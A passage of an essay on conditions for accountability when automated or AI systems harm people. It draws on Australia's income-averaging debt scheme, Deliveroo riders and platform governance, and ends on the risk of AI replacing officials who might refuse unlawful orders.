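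People first need to know what has happened to them and who is responsible. The early letters did not clearly explain the averaging, and many people paid money they did not owe. When people lack this information, an organization may receive few complaints however much harm it does. Users experimenting on the system to find out its rules are a better sign of a problem than the number of complaints. Capasso cites studies of delivery riders who rode slowly to avoid distant jobs or hid their location from the app. With AI, the people in charge may not know the rules either, so a right to an explanation is of little use unless somebody has tested the system and published the results.

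Those who speak also need protection from reprisal. After Andie Fox criticized the Australian scheme in a newspaper in 2017, the government gave a journalist details of her welfare history. Other potential critics could see the risk. Whistleblower laws cover some employees of AI companies, but not welfare claimants or delivery riders. Reprisals can also happen without anyone intending them. Under Deliveroo's system, riders who cancelled shifts to strike could automatically lose future work, and a law that forbids only deliberate retaliation would miss this. When protection fails, an organization's public critics are mostly anonymous or have already left it.

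The third condition is a means to organize. A person with one false debt can't tell whether it is a mistake or a policy. Australian campaigners set up a website, #NotMyDebt, that collected hundreds of people's stories and made the pattern visible. Chatbot users are in a worse position than a company's staff, because they don't know each other and only the company has a list of them. Frey and Schneider suggest that platforms let their users form unions, parties or other blocs. Without such groups, a company can settle complaints one at a time, and each person who accepts a private refund leaves the others with a weaker case. The Facebook votes failed in a different way, because users had a right they could use only as a group and no practical way to gather enough people to use it.

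Complaints also have to reach a body that must answer them. In Madrid, the city council has to consider any proposal that one per cent of the population supports on the city's online platform, though it can still reject it. But an answer to one person is not enough. From 2017, members of an Australian tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. An appeal would have risked a public ruling against the whole scheme. The government did not appeal, and it kept sending letters to everyone else. If the same complaint keeps succeeding and the rule stays the same, the body that answers has too little power. Capasso's rejected applicant may have no such body, because the employer and the software company can each refer the complaint to the other. A law could prevent this by making the employer responsible for any system it uses.

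Finally, enforcement must not depend on the goodwill of the organization that did the harm. In November 2019 the Australian government conceded in a federal court that one woman's debt was unlawful, and the next year it agreed to refund about A$720 million. Facebook's users had no court to appeal to when the company abolished their vote, nor did Google's employees when it dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. Enforcement can also be too weak. A developer that makes $50 million a year from an unlawful practice will continue it if the only penalty is a single payment of $5 million.

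The Australian claimants were no more valuable to their government in 2020 than in 2016, and they still had nowhere else to go. They won because they could turn to a court that the government was not willing to defy. People who can't leave can therefore influence an organization that doesn't need them, as long as it needs somebody who will take their side, such as judges, voters or its own officials.

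AI could remove that protection too. A court has no army, so it relies on officials to carry out its orders and to hesitate before breaking the law for a minister. Frey and Schneider say even foot-dragging by officials can be an effective form of voice, because officials have some power over how a policy works in practice. An AI system that collects debts may carry out an unlawful order, and if it replaces the officials, nobody is left to refuse. A legislature could require a human official to approve each debt, but an official who must approve 500 a day, or who could lose the job for refusing, would provide little more protection than the software.
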